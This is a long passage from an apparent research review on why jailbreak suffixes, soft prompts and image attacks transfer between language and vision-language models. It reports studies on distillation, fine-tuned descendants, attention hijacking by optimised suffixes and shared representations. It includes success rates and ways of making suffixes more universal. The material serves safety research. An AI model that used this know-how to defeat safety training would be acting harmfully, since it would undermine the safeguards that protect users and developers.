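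### Representations or outputs?

Distillation trains a student to produce the teacher's outputs, which also changes the student's representations. The experiment therefore makes the two models more similar in both outputs and representations, and either change could explain the extra transfer. Greater similarity in outputs would be enough, since the proof by Gupta and colleagues implies that two models with identical outputs share every jailbreak, even if their representations differ.

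Two models that respond identically to every suffix could still have low neighbour overlap. Suppose a toy model places three prompts at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3). The nearest neighbour of the first prompt is the second. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10 and have the next layer divide it by 10, the prompts move to (0, 0), (20, 0) and (0, 3), and the nearest neighbour of the first becomes the third. The neighbour lists have changed, but the model's outputs, including its response to any suffix, have not.

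Two models can also have nearly identical neighbour lists for harmless prompts but differ greatly in how hard they are to jailbreak. For example, a model and a copy with its refusal direction removed would presumably score as very similar on Alpaca prompts, even though the copy answers many requests that the original refuses unless jailbroken.

The timing within the distillation runs gives a weak hint about which kind of similarity matters. Similarity jumped early and levelled off well before the end of training, but transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity in one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. They may be right, but the mismatch would also make sense if transfer depended on how closely the student's outputs matched the teacher's, and that match kept improving after the neighbour lists had settled.

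A cleaner experiment would change one kind of similarity and hold the other fixed. For example, researchers could distil two students from the same teacher until both matched its outputs equally well, while penalising one of them for having neighbour lists like the teacher's. If suffixes from both students transferred equally well, similar outputs would be enough to explain the gain. If the penalised student's suffixes transferred less well, similar representations would have an effect beyond that of similar outputs.

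Imitation doesn't always produce transfer. Suffixes from DistilLlama2-7B barely affected Llama2-7B-Chat, the model it imitates. The two models start from the same base, so they may already have been so similar that distillation added little, as in the same-family cases above. If so, that similarity wasn't enough to make the suffixes transfer. Nobody seems to have measured the neighbour overlap for this pair. If it is high, the pair would be a good test of whether the pattern among the 20 models extends to optimised suffixes.

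### Models descended from a common parent

Fine-tuned versions of a released model are an extreme case of internal similarity, because they start from exactly the same weights. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, took eight chat models that had already been through safety training and fine-tuned each on five ordinary tasks, such as mathematics or coding. They then compared suffixes optimised on the fine-tuned model itself, on its parent, and on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B together. These are the average success rates on the five descendants of each parent, in per cent:

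| Parent | Optimised on the descendant | Optimised on the parent | Optimised on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4 | 24.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8 | 17.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4 | 17.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.0 | 30.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0 | 24.4 | 9.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 70.2 | 39.6 | 21.8 |

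Suffixes from the parent usually did better than suffixes from unrelated models. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried each parent's suffixes on the others' descendants. But even a parent's suffixes were only about a third to a little over half as successful as a direct attack. Some of that gap comes from failed searches, because a suffix counted as a transfer only if it also worked on its source.

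The most useful comparison is between the two sizes of Llama 2. Suffixes fitted to Llama 2 7B and Vicuna worked 40.2% of the time on descendants of the 7B model and 0.6% of the time on descendants of the 13B model. Direct attacks on the 13B descendants succeeded 29.6% of the time, so general resistance to attack can't explain the 0.6% rate. The two Llama 2 models presumably had much the same training data and methods, but they do not share weights. This suggests that inheriting a model's weights matters much more for suffix transfer than belonging to the same family. Perhaps only shared weights make representations similar enough for suffixes to transfer, but Tan and colleagues did not measure similarity for these pairs.

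They tested whether a parent's activations contain information about which suffixes its descendants will inherit. For each prompt with an optimised suffix, they recorded the parent's activations and noted whether the prompt jailbroke both the parent and a given descendant. They then trained a linear classifier on the results for four of the descendants and used it to predict the results for the fifth. With Llama 2 7B as the parent, accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off at about 75% or higher from around the 15th layer. This held even when the fifth model had been fine-tuned on mathematics and the other four had not.

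This kind of prediction needs no access to the target, so it is more useful than measuring the suffix push inside the target. But the probe's 75% accuracy is informative only to the extent that it beats always predicting failure. In the table above, suffixes from Llama 2 7B worked on its descendants 24.4% of the time. If the success rate in the probing experiment was similar, always predicting failure would be right about 76% of the time.

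Two further problems make it harder to tell what the probe detected in the activations, though neither rules out a real signal. First, a prompt that failed on the parent counts as a failure to transfer, so if the data included such prompts, a probe could do well just by detecting whether the parent was about to comply. Second, Tan and colleagues held out a fine-tuned model, but the same prompts may have appeared in both training and testing. If so, the probe may partly have learnt which prompts were generally effective.

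### Similar outputs and overall vulnerability

Neighbour lists and probes require access to a model's activations. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compares 82 models from 24 providers using only their responses. The researchers sent the same prompts to every model and converted each response into a vector with a separate embedding model. The distance between two models reflects how different their responses are on average. They used these distances to draw a map on which models that respond alike are close together.

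A model's position on the map predicted its overall susceptibility, measured as its attack success rate over 2,622 adversarial prompts. Helm and colleagues estimated this rate for 79 of the models from the rates of each model's five nearest neighbours. The estimates were more accurate than guessing the average for all models, whichever category of prompt they used to build the map. For most categories, the estimates were also more accurate than guessing the average for models from the same provider, so the map captures something beyond a shared developer.

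Harmless prompts did about as well as a typical harmful category. A map based on harmful prompts might show only that models that often refuse give similar responses, since refusals look much alike. That explanation is weaker for harmless prompts, but still possible, because they came from a collection of attacks and some models may have refused them anyway.

The map was most useful when only a few responses were available. Helm and colleagues compared it with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that gives each prompt one difficulty and each AI model one level of vulnerability. With ten or more prompts, the Rasch model predicted susceptibility better than the map alone. With five prompts, the Rasch model's average error was 12.5 percentage points, and combining it with the map and the observed success rate reduced the error to 10.8 points.

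In a Rasch model, the same prompts are hardest to resist for every AI model, and AI models differ only in how many prompts they resist. This simple description works well, which fits the suggestion that some jailbreaks are stronger than others against almost every model. Such differences in strength would help explain why even dissimilar pairs of models can have a high AUROC in Angell and colleagues' results.

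Two models could each comply with 40% of attacks and have none of those attacks in common, so predicting overall susceptibility falls short of predicting transfer. Helm and colleagues also used the last messages of multi-turn jailbreak conversations as prompts, not optimised suffixes, and they did not fit attacks to one model and try them on another.

They did do this with a defence, which placed one example of a harmful request and a refusal before every prompt. For each of 23 models, they picked the example that worked best and tried it on other models. The defence transferred better between models close together on the map. With a judge that looks for refusal phrases, the nearest model's example cut the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for the example from a model by the same provider. With a language model as the judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2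 points. So text selected on one model works somewhat better on models with similar outputs, at least when the text is readable and the aim is to produce refusals.

A second experiment tested Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system messages. Attack success ranged from 22% to 80%, although the weights were identical, and the map again helped identify the more vulnerable versions. Angell and colleagues give each pair of models one similarity score, which does not account for instructions a developer later adds. If a system message can change susceptibility this much, that score will miss much of what determines whether a jailbreak works on a deployed model.

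### Are models converging?

Angell and colleagues took their similarity measure from work on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical picture of the world. For example, a text predictor and a photograph classifier would both come to represent cats as closer to dogs than to treaties, because cats are in fact more like dogs. Angell and colleagues suggest that transferable jailbreaks exploit these shared representations.

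If they are right, transfer should become more common as models improve and depend less on who built them. Developers could not easily avoid it by using different data or architectures, since the similarity would come from the world the data describe.

So far, suffixes have mostly transferred less well to newer commercial models than they did to GPT-3.5. This counts against convergence but doesn't refute it, because newer models have also had more safety training, and two models could represent text almost identically and still differ in how much it takes to make them comply. The results do show that any convergence has not been enough to make suffixes transfer.

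Convergence may also matter less for suffixes than for readable jailbreaks. Models can converge on how to represent a role-play scenario or an appeal to authority because any good model of language has to capture what these mean. A string of unrelated tokens has no such meaning, so different models may represent it quite differently. Angell and colleagues measured similarity on ordinary instructions, so their scores do not show how similarly models represent these strings. Running the same neighbour comparison on requests with suffixes attached would test whether two models that represent ordinary text similarly also do so for suffixes.

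## Can attacks transfer between models whose internal representations differ?

In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues tried to explain why text jailbreaks transfer between language models but images optimised to jailbreak one model usually fail on others. They argue that representation-space attacks, unlike data-space attacks, transfer only if the models' coordinates match. Their experiments mostly support this, but their proof compares networks that behave identically, so it can't explain why suffixes transfer between real models.

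### The rotation argument

The proof uses a simplified network with two steps. The first step turns an input x into a vector φ(x) with H numbers, and the second takes the dot product of that vector with a fixed readout vector w. The output is

f(x) = w · φ(x),

which we can think of as the network's tendency to comply. A second network has the same internal vectors and the same readout vector, except that a rotation has turned all of them together. Turning two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged, so the two networks give the same output for every input.

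Suppose the first network has the readout (3, 4) and an input produces the vector (2, 1), so the output is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. In the second network, both are rotated by a quarter turn, so the readout is (−4, 3), the vector is (−1, 2), and the output is still 10. An attacker then adds a suffix that moves the first network's vector to (3, 2), which raises its output to 17. The same text moves the second network's vector to (−2, 3), and its output also rises to 17.

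An attacker who changes the internal vector directly gets a different result. In the first network, the most effective change of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which points along the readout and raises the output by 5. Adding the same change to the second network's vector has no effect on the output, because −4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 0. If the second network's representation were rotated by a half turn instead, the same change would lower its output by 5.

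The share of the effect that carries over is the cosine between the readout vector and its rotated copy, so the whole effect carries over only if the rotation leaves the readout direction unchanged, as spinning a globe leaves its axis in place.

Transfer is very unlikely if the models' representations differ by a random rotation in many dimensions. The cosine then behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector. It averages zero, and the internal change is as likely to work against the attacker as for them. With 4,096 dimensions, typical of models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the cosine's average absolute value is about 0.012, so an internal change that raises the source's output by 5 would typically move the target's by about 0.06.

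Gupta and colleagues also put a limit on lucky matches. The probability that the share carried over is at least t, in either direction, is no more than

2 × exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

With H = 4,096 and t = 0.1, the exponent is about −20.5, so the chance of unusually strong transfer is at most about 3 in a billion. With 1,024 dimensions, the limit is about 1 in 80. The average share changes much less, from 0.012 with 4,096 dimensions to 0.025 with 1,024. Typical transfer falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions, while the limit on the chance of unusually strong transfer falls exponentially.

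Real language models can be rotated too. *QuaRot* (2024) does this to reduce the computing resources they need to run. It applies a rotation to the weights that write to a model's internal vectors and the reverse rotation to the weights that read from them, so each block of layers receives the same input as before. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this works with RMSNorm, a step that rescales a vector according to its length, once engineers have merged its scaling factors into the neighbouring weights. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which a rotation would change, so engineers first have to rewrite it as RMSNorm.

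One could therefore make a copy of an open chat model that responds identically to every suffix, even though the cosine similarity between its activations and the original's is close to zero. Its refusal direction would also look unrelated to the original's. So a low cosine similarity between two models is not evidence that suffixes fail to transfer between them. Nearest-neighbour similarity avoids this problem because rotating the activations doesn't change it.

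### Attacks on internal vectors

Gupta and colleagues first tested the argument on ten ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They searched for a single change, either to the pixels or to the vectors at some internal layer, that would fool one classifier on many images. Changes to the pixels fooled the other classifiers about as often as the one they were made for, or slightly less often. Changes to the internal vectors fooled only the classifier they were made for, regardless of the layer. Sharing a design is evidently not enough to give two networks the same internal coordinates.

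The experiments on language models used soft prompts. A soft prompt is a list of vectors inserted where token embeddings would normally go. The vectors need not correspond to any tokens, so nobody could type a soft prompt into a chat window. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) points out that there is no reason to expect a vector's position in one model's embedding space to mean anything in another's.

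Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and tried each prompt on the other models with embedding vectors of the same length. Some of these prompts jailbroke the model they were optimised on, but they almost never worked on another. The search was unstable, and its success depended heavily on the random starting point. They acknowledge that this limits their conclusions about language models.

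The researchers then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights on three datasets and saved several versions during training, which gave 13 closely related models including the original. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, and many worked as well on the model they were transferred to as on the one they were trained on.

To see whether geometry could explain the difference, Gupta and colleagues ran 100 ordinary texts through the models and compared their internal vectors using two measures. The first was the average cosine between two models' vectors for the same text. The second was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which computes the dot product between the vectors for every pair of texts within each model, then measures how well the two models' dot products agree. Rotating all of one model's vectors together changes the average cosine but not the CKA.

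| | Fine-tuned versions of one model | Independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | above 0.9 | below 0.05 |
| CKA | above 0.99 | about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Soft prompts did not transfer between some independent pairs that scored about as high on CKA as the fine-tuned versions did, so a high CKA is not enough for transfer. The average cosine cleanly separates the independent pairs from the fine-tuned versions. This fits the rotation argument, since a soft prompt works only if the target uses the same coordinates as the source. "Geometric alignment" in this paper is therefore a much stricter condition than the representation similarity that Angell and colleagues measured.

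The high CKA scores may also be weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. CKA normally involves subtracting each model's average vector first, but the formula Gupta and colleagues print omits this step. Without it, two models can score near 1 just because all the vectors within each model share a large common component, even if the models arrange the texts very differently.

Fine-tuned versions of one model share coordinates and also respond similarly to most inputs, so results from them can't show that differing coordinates alone stop soft prompts from transferring between independent models. Wu, Wu and Mou (2023) tested this more directly in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, using a harmless task. They optimised soft prompts that made small language models fill in facts, such as a person's place of birth. Prompts used unchanged on another model produced the right answer 0.1% to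 6.3% of the time, compared with 41% to 52% for prompts optimised on the target model itself.

They then described each vector by its cosines with the embeddings of thousands of tokens that both models shared, and searched the target's embedding space for a vector with the same pattern of cosines. They report that the translated prompts transferred much better. So at least some of what a soft prompt contains can carry over to another model once it is translated into that model's coordinates.

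Wu and colleagues also turned soft prompts into text by replacing each vector with the nearest real token. For prompts optimised on the smaller version of BERT, a language model from Google, this cut accuracy on that model from 51% to 13%. The five other models scored 11% to 12% with the same text, so nearly all of the remaining accuracy transferred. This is what one would expect if text transfers between models and raw vectors don't, although the models may have got some of those answers right from the question alone.

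Vectors can still transfer better than text between closely related models. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), soft prompts for a vision task lost most of their benefit when researchers moved them to another version of the same model. But on 18 of 20 datasets, they still worked better in the second version than the first model's written description of them. Turning a vector into words loses information, and between similar models this loss can matter more than the mismatch in coordinates.

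### Images that jailbreak one model

A vision-language model takes images as well as text as input. In the most common design, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small network called a projector converts these into vectors the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the text embeddings.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 vision-language models. They used gradients to alter an image until the model answered harmful requests. This worked on every model they attacked, and one image worked with many different requests. But the images had little or no effect on other models, even when the source and target had the same vision encoder or the same language model. Optimising one image on eight models at once didn't improve transfer.

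Image attacks transferred partially between models that were nearly the same. Four models had started from identical weights, but three had received extra training data. An image optimised on the fourth raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the fourth itself. Images also worked on later versions of a model saved during the same training run, but the effect faded as training continued. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40% with the image and 30% without it.

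Another pair of models also started from the same weights but shared no image jailbreaks. The developers trained one model's projector alone before training it together with the language model, and trained the other's projector and language model together from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the way image information enters the language model is critical to transfer. Images made using eight very similar models as sources worked nearly as well on most targets as a direct attack, but still failed on the model whose projector was first trained alone. They stress that they do not claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

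Gupta and colleagues also think the projector is responsible. Using 100 ordinary images, they found no pair of models with closely matching vectors just after the projector, but by the last layer, models built on the same language model represented the images very similarly. When the team skipped the vision encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attacks did transfer.

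That result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that attacks transfer when representations match, because the attack was inserted where the models' representations of images were least alike. Perhaps models built on related language models process an inserted vector similarly, even if their projectors represent ordinary images differently. If so, the similarity of two models' representations of ordinary inputs can poorly predict how they respond to an attack.

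Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture instead that transfer depends on how many options the search has. There are around 10^100 possible suffixes of the length used in the 2023 attacks, but about 10^1,900,000 possible images of 512 by 512 pixels. With so many options, a search can easily find an image that exploits quirks of the source model. This would also explain why jailbreaking eight models with one image took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. Soft prompts also give the search many options, so their failure to transfer fits either explanation. But the number of options can't be the whole reason, since altered images do transfer between classifiers.

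More recent work suggests that mismatched projectors make transfer harder but not impossible. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report image jailbreaks that transfer between model families, and attribute earlier failures to overfitting to the source model. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), which tested images altered to make a model give a particular answer, reports notably better transfer between models with similar vision encoders. In the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, a shared vision encoder made no difference to transfer.

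### Text suffixes on the same kind of model

Gupta and colleagues also attacked vision-language models using text inputs and no images. They used GCG to optimise each suffix on two models from one family, then tested it on 14 others. Suffixes from each of the eight source pairs worked on some of the other models, but success rates ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the target.

The conditions probably favoured transfer. Many of the models seem to combine the same few language models with different vision encoders, so without an image, some targets were closely related to the source. Turning a language model into a vision-language model may also undo some of its safety training, as Gupta and colleagues note. But a suffix optimised on two models based on Mistral also transferred to an unrelated model based on Google's Gemma, which gave a response with the highest harmfulness score.

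The loss did not reliably indicate whether a suffix worked. Some suffixes that drew harmful answers had a much higher loss than others that failed, because those answers looked nothing like the search's target response. The same suffix can therefore jailbreak two models even if its loss is low on one and high on the other. This is another reason to doubt that comparing losses or gradients will be enough to predict transfer.

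### Why would separately trained models agree on strange strings?

Unlike the two networks in the proof, language models from different developers compute different functions. They still respond similarly to much ordinary text, presumably because they learnt from similar text. But training data contains almost no strings like the optimised suffixes, so training doesn't directly force the models to respond to them in the same way. Two models could respond alike to every normal question even if no suffix jailbreaks both.

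A hypothetical example, not taken from Gupta and colleagues, shows what is missing. Suppose a string's effect on each model is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that model, and the search picks strings with a large total effect on the source. If the parts are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a suffix with an effect of 6 on the source will have an average effect of 3 on the target. If the shared part accounts for only a tenth of the variance, the average effect on the target is 0.6. Either result is possible whether or not the two models use the same coordinates.

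Researchers could estimate the size of the shared part by adding the same few thousand random strings to a set of requests and recording how much each string changes each model's probability of refusing. In the simple model, the correlation between the two models' changes is the fraction of a suffix's effect that transfers. Optimised suffixes may behave differently from random strings, but a correlation near zero would make any transfer between the two models more surprising.

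The shared part may be small for nonsense suffixes. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, jailbreaks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than jailbreaks written in a cipher. The paper's explanation is that natural language draws on representations that models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of particular models. By the same reasoning, nonsense suffixes should transfer about as badly as ciphers. Many do fail to transfer, but this reasoning doesn't explain why others succeed.

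The rotation argument rules out any geometric explanation that requires two models' vectors to point the same way. It doesn't affect explanations based on relations within each model, such as the suffix push, which is the same in a rotated copy. If a suffix pushes two independently trained models by similar amounts, the models share a real similarity that needs to be explained.

Shared geometry might provide one. If two models arrange requests in the same pattern, and both base refusal on the same part of it, they should respond alike as long as the pattern holds. The proof doesn't establish whether it holds for strings unlike anything in the training data.

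### What happens to the comparison with images

The gradient alignment found between image classifiers fits the rotation argument. The gradient with respect to the pixels depends only on how the output changes with the input, so a classifier and its rotated copy have identical input gradients.

Vision-language models are a harder case. An altered image is a data-space attack by the ordinary definition, since all these models can read the same image. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper by Gupta and colleagues, argues that images in effect work as representation-space attacks, because each model passes images through its own projector, whereas text enters through a shared tokenizer.

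But model families have different tokenizers, and each language model has its own embedding table, which is as specific to that model as a projector is. If two vision-language models computed the same function, every image jailbreak would transfer between them, even if their projectors differed. The failures to transfer therefore mean the models respond differently to the altered images. Their projectors may well be the cause, but calling image jailbreaks representation-space attacks doesn't establish this.

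Image jailbreaks also transferred poorly between Meta's Chameleon models, which turn images into tokens and don't use a projector of this kind. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models also represent images differently from one another, but their experiments cover only models with projectors.

Transfer is also tested differently in classifiers and vision-language models. Researchers usually measure it between classifiers trained on the same dataset, like the ten ResNet18 networks. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* argues that this practice has probably made transfer look easier than it would be in real attacks. Any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier, but an image jailbreak has to get useful answers to many harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues point out that the image attacks others had transferred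 between vision-language models often had easier aims, such as getting toxic text in general or an answer to one particular request. They don't know which of these differences matters most.

The text suffixes and the failed image jailbreaks are more closely matched, because both studies mainly used models from the same collection, Prismatic, and both aimed for harmful answers to many requests. Text sometimes transferred where images almost never did, so the models' general resistance to jailbreaks can't explain the gap. But text and images differ in how they enter the model and in how finely an attacker can adjust them. An experiment that restricted image changes to a small fixed set of patterns, about as limited as a choice of tokens, would help separate the effects of these two differences. If images still failed to transfer, the projectors would be the more likely cause.

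## Which other explanations fit the evidence?

Even if two models share the right geometry, we still need to explain why they share it and how the same text causes the relevant change inside each of them. Researchers have looked for answers in how a suffix captures a model's attention, the data models learn from, fragile patterns that many models pick up, and the search used to find suffixes. Some of these could explain why models share geometry, while others could explain transfer without it.

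### Suffixes that crowd out the request

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif give the most detailed account of how suffixes work inside a model. They worked mainly with Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google. They ran GCG on 300 harmful requests, fitting each suffix to a single request, and also kept suffixes from intermediate steps, which gave 1,200 suffixes. Combining these with 741 harmful instructions produced nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Many of the suffixes come from the same searches, so they are less varied than 1,200 separately generated suffixes would be.

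Information moves between tokens only through attention, so researchers can block it from passing from one group of tokens to another without changing the rest of the model. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, blocking information from the suffix to the template tokens just before the response made nearly every attack fail. Blocking it from the suffix to other tokens, including those of the response, only occasionally did.

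To check whether the cut only stopped the model from choosing a compliant first word, Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the response to begin with a compliant phrase and repeated the test. For most suffixes, the cut still stopped over 60% of the attacks. A suffix evidently does more than produce the compliant opening that the search optimises for.

They also ran the test in reverse, using 300 pairs of prompts with the same instruction but different suffixes, one successful and one not. When they copied the attention layers' output at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one, most of the failures became jailbreaks. This doesn't isolate the suffix's effect, because the copied output also reflects the instruction, but it does trace most of the difference between success and failure to a few tokens at the end of the prompt.

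To measure the suffix's share, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that the attention output at a token is a sum of contributions from that token and those before it. The suffix's dominance at the last template token is

(suffix's contribution · total output) ÷ (length of total output)².

If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the rest of the prompt contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix's dominance is then 12/16, or 0.75, and the rest of the prompt has the remaining 0.25. GCG suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of other endings of similar length, including formatting instructions and handwritten commands to agree. In the later layers, the harmful instruction contributed almost nothing.

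More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance in layer 20 was 0.55, so dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in universality rank. On a small Qwen2.5 model, the correlation across 100 suffixes was 0.62 in the best layer. The relationship also held when dominance was measured only on prompts that the model refused, so dominance is not just a sign that the model is about to comply.

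There is also some causal evidence. When the search for suffixes also rewarded attention to the suffix, average universality rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5.

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with a simpler measure. When they added GCG suffixes to 100 harmful prompts, the model's final activation for the whole prompt strongly resembled its activation for the suffix alone. The two activations had almost no resemblance when the suffix was a row of exclamation marks.

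All of this concerns universality within a model. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested each suffix only on the model they had fitted it to. Their account predicts that a suffix will transfer to a target model only if it also dominates the target's template tokens. The account doesn't explain why that would happen, given that the target has its own attention layers and usually its own template.

Hijacking is compatible with the refusal account and may be an earlier step in the same process. If a suffix crowds out the instruction, little of what would trigger refusal reaches the template tokens. The result would be a large suffix push, as Arditi and colleagues saw with the one suffix they studied. Ben-Tov and colleagues focused on how much the suffix contributes and left its relation to known directions, such as refusal, for later work.

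### Learning from the same text, or from each other

Zou and colleagues find it unsurprising that suffixes developed on Vicuna work on OpenAI's models, since they regard Vicuna as "in some sense a distilled version of ChatGPT-3.5". In image research, attacks often transfer much better between a model and its imitator than between independent models. Zou and colleagues propose testing this explanation by building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether attacks on those models improve.

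Their own results give the imitation account mixed support. The Vicuna suffixes had no effect on Claude 2, as expected if transfer depends on imitation. But they raised the success rate on Google's PaLM-2, which Vicuna did not imitate, by about as much as on OpenAI's models. The comparison is uneven, though, because PaLM-2 had eight chances to comply with each request.

Zou and colleagues also compared suffixes from several sets of source models by their average success on a group of closed models. The best suffixes came from Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. This is close to the test they proposed, but an average over targets can't show whether the gain was specific to Claude. If the suffixes did better on every target, something would have to make these models good sources in general.

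Later experiments with imitation also gave mixed results. Angell and colleagues distilled student models from teacher models, and suffixes found on the students transferred better to their teachers. However, suffixes found on DistilLlama2-7B barely affected the model it was trained to imitate.

Zou and colleagues suggest a broader version of the explanation, in which some transfer may be normal among any models trained on similar sources, even if none imitates another. Their evidence is that their suffixes also worked on Bard and Claude, which probably differ a good deal from Vicuna in design and training. But this version doesn't easily explain why transfer rates range from zero to nearly 100%, since most large models learn from similar web text.

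The contrast is especially sharp in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, where Lin and colleagues fitted GCG suffixes to Llama-2-7B-Chat and tried them on 520 harmful requests. The success rate was 1.4% on Llama-2-13B-Chat, whose training was presumably the most similar to the 7B model's, and 1.7% on Llama 3.1 8B, but 92% on Vicuna-13B and 96% on a Mistral model.

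The high figures probably overstate transfer, because Lin and colleagues counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as a success, and Vicuna often answers requests with no suffix if asked several times. The low figures are harder to dismiss, because lenient counting would normally raise them. The success rate on GPT-4 also depended on the requests, and was 27% on this set and 87% on a second set of 100. But its responses to the second set averaged only 2.27 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

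Shared training data can't explain why the suffixes failed on the source's closest relative but worked on Vicuna, so the target's safety training must matter as well. Perhaps similar data leads two models to react similarly to a string, while safety training determines how strong the reaction must be before the model complies.

Shared training data and imitation are both plausible causes of shared geometry, so they are alternative explanations only if they can produce transfer without it. For example, an imitator might copy its teacher's tendency to open responses with certain phrases. A suffix that triggers those phrases could then work on both models even if they represent most inputs differently.

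### Fragile patterns that many models learn

Another explanation comes from image research. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. People don't notice these patterns, so the change looks meaningless to them. Classifiers trained on similar images are likely to learn many of the same patterns, so an attack that reverses them for one classifier should affect others too.

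In their definition, a feature is any number computed from an image. If the two labels are +1 and −1, a feature is useful when the product of label and feature is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. For example, if the average is 0.5 and an attacker can lower it by at most 0.2, it stays positive at 0.3 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.8, it falls to −0.3, and the feature points to the wrong label on average.

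To show that fragile features contain real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looked wrong. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog slightly so that a standard classifier called it a cat, then label it "cat". In one version, they gave all the images from each class the same new label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A new classifier trained on this version still labelled 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet, it got 64.4%. The classifiers must have learnt something useful from the tiny alterations.

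In this experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images that they had altered to fool a ResNet-50. Some designs then classified ordinary images more accurately than others. When those designs were trained normally instead, attacks made for the ResNet-50 also fooled them more often. This fits the idea that attacks transfer between models that learn the same fragile features. But the experiment covered only five designs, and resembling the ResNet-50 in other ways might make a network both learn more from the altered images and be fooled more often by the attacks.

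Ilyas and colleagues accept that attacks can have other causes. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed image alterations that don't transfer between models and don't contain anything useful for a new classifier to learn. So attacks can exploit either patterns in the data or quirks of one model. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that fragile features may not be very alien, because they rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones.

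For image classifiers, shared features would explain why gradients align. Suppose the first entry in two models' gradients comes from a fragile feature that both have learnt, and each of the other two entries comes from a feature that only one has learnt. Gradients of (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. Without the shared feature, they would be (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a cosine of zero.

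In text, the equivalent might be a pattern of tokens that often comes before a helpful answer in the training data, even though it would give a person no reason to comply. Some suffixes have a more obvious meaning. Zou and colleagues noticed that one of theirs contained a fairly readable instruction to restate something with a word of agreement. It seemed to them that suffixes fitted to more requests and models tended to be more readable, although some suffixes had little visible structure. If they are right, searching on several models may favour the parts of a suffix that any competent reader of English would respond to.

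The closest test across models comes from Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for garbled versions of ordinary sentences from which two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could recover the original. Then they asked five other models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, questions about the garbled text. One set of questions concerned invented people and companies, so a model couldn't answer from memory, and the other used simple arithmetic problems. As a control, they shuffled the words of the original and added special characters, which was also where their search had started. These were the five models' average scores, in per cent:

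| Text | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 88 |
| Optimised gibberish | 80 | 54 |
| Shuffled words | 54 | 27 |

The search raised scores by about 26 points on both tests for models that were not used in it. Strings that look like noise can therefore contain something that separately trained models all use. But these strings started as the words of the sentence, and Duan and colleagues conclude that models ignore the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. A jailbreak suffix, by contrast, usually starts as arbitrary tokens and is meant to change how the model responds to a request that is already clear.

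Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on garbled versions of 1,000 instructions, and these models followed instructions about as well as ones trained on the originals. This resembles a text version of the experiment with false labels, but it is weaker evidence. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B scored 58% after training on the garbled instructions, 57% with random tokens in their place and 60% with no instructions. Most of the benefit on those questions may have come from the answers, which Duan and colleagues had left in ordinary English.

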